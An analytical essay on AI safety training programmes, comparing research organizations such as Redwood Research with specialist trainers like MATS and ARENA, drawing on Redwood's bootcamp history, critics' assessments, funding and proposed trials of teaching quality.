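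The question was also about influence on careers, which can differ greatly from learning. Someone who had already decided to work on AI safety might learn excellent skills at a bootcamp but not name it among their top four influences. Bergal thinks that programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas articles and other content have to be very good. If she is right, the number of people who name a programme is weak evidence of how well it teaches.

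Her view of written content somewhat supports Cotton-Barratt's case for outreach by people who know the problems well. Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, got more mentions than any bootcamp or fellowship in the table. But the survey, like Cotton-Barratt's examples, leaves out knowledgeable writers whom nobody read.

### Training for people who won't be researchers

Programmes mostly measure whether they produce researchers. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) argues that this aim is too narrow. He counted over 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and governance and knew of only three for people who don't want to do research. Each of the three accepted 2% of applicants or fewer. He also cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and dealing with the media.

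Clay thinks the fellowships act as a filter even for jobs outside research. Their alumni can more easily show employers that they care about AI safety, so a former research fellow may get a management job ahead of an experienced manager. Someone who just misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government, but has no comparable route into the field. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the subject and rated his confidence as medium or lower.

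A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed about the managers. He would choose the former research fellow, because he had taught technical people to manage but could not teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set a research team's priorities. Another commenter tried teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization, and they all dropped out. These are good reasons to want technical people managing research teams, but they apply less well to jobs in journalism or advocacy.

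Clay neither claims nor offers evidence that researchers caused the imbalance by running the programmes. MATS mainly trains researchers even though it has no research group of its own. But researchers who design a course will naturally prepare people for the career they know. If a programme is meant to train policy advisers, the argument for active practitioners would support using teachers who currently work in policy, and technical researchers might be a poor choice.

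The range of programmes has since widened a little. ML4Good created a governance version of its bootcamp, and a later comment on Clay's post mentions a field-building track at MATS. Counting papers would miss most of what these programmes are for.

### The missing comparison

None of these evaluations compares similar trainees taught by active researchers and by full-time teachers. Comparing the results of the Center for AI Safety, a combined organization, with those of ARENA, a specialist, would be almost meaningless. The Center for AI Safety taught undergraduates online in 2022, while ARENA taught a group in London in 2026, nearly half of whom had or were studying for a doctorate.

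ARENA could randomly divide each round into two groups that do the same exercises, one with active researchers as teaching assistants and one with full-time teachers. Markers who didn't know which group each participant was in would then mark the final projects. With 13 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind. Detecting a benefit as large as the one for Maastricht's master's students would take about 400 participants, or fifteen rounds, which would take five years at ARENA's recent pace.

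A better design would have each participant learn from both kinds of teacher. ARENA teaches for about 20 days before the final projects, so it could give each group a researcher on ten randomly chosen days and a full-time teacher on the other ten. Participants would take a short test on each day's material at the end of that day. As in the Northwestern study, each participant's general ability would affect both sides of the comparison equally. If a person's scores on different days were otherwise independent, 26 participants could be enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in daily scores.

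If only two researchers and two full-time teachers taught the whole round, the result might depend on one unusually good or bad teacher, so ARENA would have to repeat the trial with different people. Daily tests would also miss benefits that take years to appear, as those benefits did for the future prizewinners' students whom Ma and colleagues followed. To find out whether researchers produce better researchers, ARENA or someone else would have to track both groups of participants and judge their work several years later.

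## How Redwood, MATS and others combined or separated the two

AI safety organizations have arranged research and training in different ways, and a few have changed the arrangement after trying it. Their histories can show that doing research can improve training or outreach and suggest how, but not how often this happens or whether the same improvement would have happened anyway. If an organization does research and runs a popular course, that is weak evidence that the research improved the course. The evidence is much better if its staff changed the course and gave their own experiments as the reason.

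Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley that started work in 2021, has an unusually detailed public history. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, discuss the organization's past at length and blame themselves for much of what went wrong. Their willingness to admit mistakes makes them more believable, but they were speaking from memory. For example, Shlegeris recalled about 40 people at the first bootcamp, but a few months after the bootcamp ended, Redwood Research gave the number as 28.

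The table shows how Redwood's research, training and staff changed. Redwood's first project used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

| Period | Main research | Training | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Adversarial training | None yet | 6 or 7 |
| Winter 2021–22 | Adversarial training and interpretability | First MLAB bootcamp, 28 participants | 12 |
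| Summer 2022 | Adversarial training and interpretability | Second MLAB, about 40 places | 20, including interns |
| Winter 2022–23 | Interpretability, with growing doubts | REMIX, 30 to 50 participants | 10 to 15 researchers |
| 2025 | AI control | Supervision of interns and MATS fellows | 12 |

### Redwood's machine-learning bootcamps

Redwood ran the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. Participants spent three weeks doing intensive machine-learning exercises, mostly programming in pairs. Redwood hoped that some would join its research teams, others would do good research elsewhere, and the rest would use the skills in other valuable work. Shlegeris estimates that about 70% of the purpose was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well.

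Shlegeris took the format from his own time as a student. At 19 he had attended App Academy, a bootcamp for web developers, where many of his classmates were older people whose first careers had gone badly. He remembered how hard they all worked, and how much easier it was to keep programming for hours when somebody nearby could help with small obstacles. A person could learn this without doing AI research. But the exercises did reflect his slightly unusual views on how to do machine-learning research. Participants built many small programs instead of reproducing whole papers, partly because of those views and partly to get faster feedback.

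Redwood's plans for the second round, in August 2022, contain the clearest example in its history of research spilling over into teaching. Redwood told applicants to expect more material on the interpretability of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its staff had spent much of the time since the first round on this research and had formed more opinions about it, which is the mechanism that defenders of combined organizations describe. Redwood also hoped to cover the content more efficiently, but it credited that to having taught the course once before.

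About four months later, Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in the research they had added. An organization that teaches what it is currently learning will teach opinions it soon revises. The added material may still have been useful, since other groups continued with interpretability and ARENA built a chapter of its course around it. But a participant who took Redwood's choice of topics as a guide to what the field needed would have been relying on what one team believed at the time.

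The bootcamp helped Redwood recruit. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not take a job immediately, so Redwood may have hired about a third of those who could. Greenblatt also came to Redwood through MLAB. He had agreed to write course material and work as a teaching assistant, and he was soon doing research there. He later led much of Redwood's most successful work, so recruiting him may have been the bootcamp's greatest benefit to its research. That benefit came from meeting a good researcher, and it does not show that research made the teaching better.

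### REMIX and the doubts about interpretability

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood ran REMIX, a bootcamp in which junior people applied Redwood's interpretability methods to AI models. By then its researchers had reason to doubt those methods. They had found a way to score explanations of how a model works, and when they scored explanations published over the years, the results were unimpressive.

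Greenblatt had also tried to explain how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word, which he and Shlegeris had thought might be possible. He found a great many small rules, such as giving a word more attention if it had a capital letter, and further rules that corrected the earlier ones. He could not find a simple summary that predicted what the models would do. Most of this work was never published.

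Greenblatt's attempt is a good example of how researchers gain the knowledge from failure that the practitioners' case relies on. Outsiders could not read about it, but people training at Redwood could have asked him. Redwood had this knowledge and still trained dozens of people in the same area. Shlegeris remembers walking alone around the classroom during a week's break in the bootcamp, wondering whether interpretability was worth so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt thinks they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

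If Greenblatt is right, Redwood brought people in to use methods that its leaders already doubted. If the doubts mostly came during the break instead, participants had already committed their winter to the subject. A bootcamp has to choose its subject and participants well in advance, while researchers can change their minds in a week. An organization that does both research and training can therefore be among the first to learn that an approach is failing, but still too late to help its current trainees.

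In 2023, anonymous critics assessed REMIX more harshly in a long EA Forum post about Redwood. They had sent Redwood a draft and received corrections. They estimated that the programme involved 30 to 50 junior people, and concluded from conversations that many of the projects had too little mentorship and failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also questioned whether the programme had been worth running even on optimistic assumptions, because Redwood did not plan to pursue the agenda for more than another six months.

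By the critics' count, Redwood had 15 researchers at its peak, including people on trial periods, and 10 when the critics wrote. Even if all of them had supervised participants, each would have had between two and five. Five is a lot of people to guide through separate research problems while doing one's own research.

The critics were more concerned about experience. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they compared to having just finished a doctorate, and Shlegeris had a limited background in machine learning. Greenblatt partly agrees. He says many of the mistakes of that period happened because they weren't yet very good researchers and had poor judgement about how to prioritize and when to give up. REMIX's supervisors were active researchers, so if the critics are right, being active in research was not enough. This fits the evidence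 that doctoral students benefited from having stronger researchers as supervisors.

### The defence of MLAB

In the comments, someone from ARC Evals, a group that tested the abilities of AI systems and later became METR, defended Redwood's training. The commenter, who admitted to being socially very close to Redwood, called MLAB very well designed and taught, and the best learning experience they had ever had by a fairly wide margin. They also said that Redwood's field-building had become ARC Evals' largest single source of hires. Three employees and two people on trial had come through MLAB, REMIX, or working at or applying to Redwood. Another commenter was also impressed by MLAB's quality, but thought that running it might distract Redwood from its main work.

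Five people is not many, though ARC Evals was small. It had also used Redwood's office space when it was starting, so some of the hires may have come through mutual contacts. The praise for the teaching is more informative, because the commenter was comparing MLAB with other courses they had taken. Even the anonymous critics mentioned MLAB's positive reviews.

The critics' main complaint about training was about REMIX, and the praise for teaching was about MLAB, so both could be right. MLAB staff taught a prepared sequence of exercises, while REMIX staff had to supervise research projects, which depends much more on management. The commenter from ARC Evals thought Redwood's management had not been great, and had advised that Shlegeris get coaching and that employees hear specific praise at least once a week. Good management matters less to a participant working through good exercises than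 to one whose research project is failing and who needs a supervisor to notice. Redwood's staff were doing research during both programmes, so research alone cannot explain why one might have gone better than the other.

A programme can also help people even when its research produces nothing useful. Gabriel Wu attended REMIX while a student at Harvard. It introduced him to the people working around Redwood, and he applied for an internship there the following summer. He went on to lead Harvard's AI safety student group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal asked him and a few others for their stories because she thought they were doing valuable work, so his career doesn't show what usually happened to REMIX participants.

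### Recruitment and an overstated result

Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months and wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work. Shlegeris now calls the growth plan foolish. The plan also affected how Redwood presented its research.

Redwood's adversarial training project tried to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a story with somebody getting injured. The first version of the paper overstated the results. Several people objected, and Shlegeris found the criticism from Holden Karnofsky, who worked for Redwood's main funder, the most helpful. Redwood then published an apology and a more cautious account. Shlegeris attributes the overstatement to pressure to appear strong and competent when Redwood was competing with Anthropic for the same recruits.

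An organization that attracts trainees and staff through its research has an extra reason to exaggerate that research, while one that specializes in training may be tempted to exaggerate how many of its graduates find jobs. Redwood's researchers understood their results better than anyone else, but outside criticism was needed to get the claim corrected, as in the disputes about forecasting bots.

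### After the bootcamps

Redwood shrank as adversarial training went poorly and its leaders lost faith in interpretability. Some staff wanted to leave, Shlegeris wanted some to leave, and often both were true. Redwood had four full-time staff left when it wrote its first paper on AI control in 2023. Later, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were the only researchers left.

Redwood has since grown again, and its staff now supervise people who come through MATS. Adam Kaufman, for example, met Shlegeris at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety group, applied to MATS and did the programme at Redwood. He enjoyed it so much that he took time off from university to stay. MATS can handle admissions and general support in such cases, while Redwood provides the research problem and a supervisor who knows it well, so Redwood no longer needs to run a whole programme to train people.

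Including trainees in research can slow it down. Two or three people finished the first control paper in about four months. The follow-up, Ctrl-Z, which studied AI agents that take many actions in a row, took 16 or 17 months. Several MATS fellows and other temporary contributors worked on it at different times, and Greenblatt thinks having people come and go is often very inefficient.

The extra year also had causes other than training people. For part of that time, only one person was working on the project full time. Shlegeris's first version of the test environment was also poor, whereas a convenient one happened to be available for the first paper. Many of the people who worked on Ctrl-Z, including some who had little experience at the time, now do productive research on control at Redwood. Redwood therefore got back some of the effort it had put into training them, which a training specialist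 whose graduates work elsewhere would not.

Redwood also writes for other researchers. Greenblatt complains that many people who want to work on AI safety lack a shared basic picture of the field. He and Shlegeris often meet people who confuse methods for preventing a model from having harmful aims with methods for limiting the damage if it already has them. They guess that only a few dozen people understand the main ideas well enough to discuss the disagreements precisely. Greenblatt would like a textbook. A team running a course could use these observations, which a participant survey would probably miss.

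Redwood has hired people partly to write blog posts, but Shlegeris is not sure how much good such posts do. Greenblatt says that Paul Christiano, a researcher who influenced much of Redwood's early work, came to think his own blog had mostly not been useful, because readers either weren't influenced by it or would have worked out the same ideas anyway. Shlegeris, however, thinks that he and Greenblatt learned a lot from it. Evidently a researcher can understand a subject very well and still be unable to tell whether explaining it to others has helped, which supports the sceptics' view that outreach needs its own feedback.

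### MATS and its visiting mentors

MATS runs the programme and leaves its visiting mentors to choose and direct the research. Its staff don't have to decide which research agenda is best, but they must choose the mentors. A specialist organization therefore still needs some judgement about research, though it can get outside advice on a few dozen mentors more easily than on hundreds of projects.

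Ryan Kidd, who has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022, got to know the programme as a trainee. He joined the pilot programme during a physics doctorate in Australia and continued to its research phase with John Wentworth as his mentor. He then sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve MATS, and they invited him to join the team. His scientific training may have helped him write the document, but many of his suggestions probably came from having been a participant. MATS obtained this feedback by hiring a trainee, which did not require a research group.

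Having many mentors also protects a programme from what happened at REMIX, by making it less likely that all of a year's trainees will learn methods their teachers soon stop believing in. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has 40 trainees and that there is a 40% chance that the leaders of any given research agenda will give it up within a year. If all the trainees work on one agenda, there is a 40% chance that all of them will be affected. If they work on ten agendas in groups of four, each trainee's risk is still 40% and an average of 16 will be affected, but the chance that all 40 will be is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The real chance would be higher because researchers in a small field tend to lose faith in the same ideas at the same time.

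Despite that risk, trainees at a combined organization can help each other if they all work on related problems, and one good supervisor can move between projects without learning a new subject each time. This advantage is greatest when the agenda is promising, which is hard to know beforehand.

When Bergal interviewed him for her 2026 post, Shlegeris said that MATS and Redwood had represented different philosophies about how to increase the amount of technical AI safety research. He thought it was very unclear which was better, but that MATS looked "at the very least competitive". He said it had contributed to a huge amount of research that he was glad to have, and he thought events had discredited any rule of thumb under which people shouldn't have worked there in its early days.

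Shlegeris's opinion is more credible because he runs Redwood and had no obvious reason to flatter MATS. But Redwood benefits from MATS fellows, and he was talking to a member of the team that funds MATS. He was also comparing how much research the organizations had helped to produce, which depends on their size, so MATS could produce more than Redwood while teaching each person less.

He encourages Redwood's staff to do some field-building and plans to do a lot himself. Greenblatt told Bergal that direct work and field-building are complementary, and that people who do direct work should spend more of their time on field-building. A Redwood researcher could do this by supervising a MATS fellow, which wouldn't require Redwood to run its own courses.

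### Other arrangements

Redwood's other large field-building project was Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. MLAB took place there, and Redwood promised participants regular communal lunches and events in a building also used by staff from several other AI safety organizations. According to the anonymous critics, Redwood had received just over $21 million by 2023, a third of it for Constellation. Constellation now describes itself more as a research centre, with its own fellowships and visitors, than as one organization's office. In 2026 it was looking for a new chief executive.

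One good reason to run such an office separately is that many groups depend on it and need steady management, while a research organization may sensibly shrink from 20 people to a handful when its agenda fails. The critics also worried that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could not judge Redwood's work impartially, because it paid Redwood for office space that its own staff used and had other close ties to Redwood's leaders. Although daily contact can help trainees find out what researchers really think, it can also make it harder for a funder to turn down people its staff see regularly.

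FAR.AI, another research organization, has kept its research and its events together. Bergal lists FAR.AI's events among her team's largest grantees, which suggests that they have their own funding. If so, the events team would not have to compete with FAR.AI's researchers for all of its money. Sceptics of combined organizations imagine the reverse, with research and field-building sharing a budget and little else. FAR.AI's arrangement would help a field-building team that wants researchers nearby but doesn't want to lose its budget whenever an experiment needs more computing power.

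The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from research towards public communication. Shlegeris, who used to work there, says that by 2021 it had more or less given up on the main technical project he had worked on. MIRI's history could help show whether past research experience is enough for good outreach, because people who had worked on the problem for years went on to explain it to the public. Outside experts could check whether MIRI's public claims became less accurate as its research wound down. But the subject was also changing quickly, and MIRI was addressing a wider audience, so even a clear change in accuracy might have another cause.

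Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, relies on its founders' judgement of research more than MATS does. The former field-builder on LessWrong praised that judgement, but the organization's record provides little evidence for or against it. The organization does not appear in Bergal's list of the most common influences on people's careers in 2023, but, like MATS, it was young then. A list of its successful visitors would not be enough evidence either, since people who were already good researchers in another discipline might have done well anywhere.

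A better test would use only visitors the organization accepted, so that all of them had received similar help. Its founders and some well-informed people who don't do research would each rank the visitors' original proposals without knowing how the projects turned out. If the founders' rankings predicted the quality of the visitors' later work much better than the non-researchers' rankings, that would support the claim that research experience helps people choose agendas.

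### Survival and spin-offs

Counting how many combined and specialist organizations survive would be easier than any of these tests, but the result would be hard to interpret, because an organization can close while its research is going well. After writing the first control paper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered dissolving Redwood and joining AI companies to put the ideas into practice. If they had, Redwood would have counted as a failure even though its research was going better than ever.

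Survival also depends on funders. The critics report that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had little or no track record, and another $10 million in 2022. That money allowed Redwood to survive several unsuccessful projects. Redwood never received a further $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had granted it. MATS, Constellation and BlueDot also receive large grants from Open Philanthropy, so if its staff came to prefer specialists, more specialists would survive even if they didn't train people better.

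New organizations are an equally uncertain measure. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS in early 2023, where he concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. MATS may have helped him reach that conclusion, but he had been preparing to work on AI safety since his first week at university in 2015 and was doing research on it before he joined the programme. Someone with that background might have founded an organization after attending almost any good programme, or without attending one.

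Redwood had serious discussions with the researchers Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah about joining, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks either of them would have helped Redwood make much better use of a larger staff. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running research then than he does now. If Shlegeris is right, hiring either one might have let Redwood keep growing in 2023 with the same combination of research and training.
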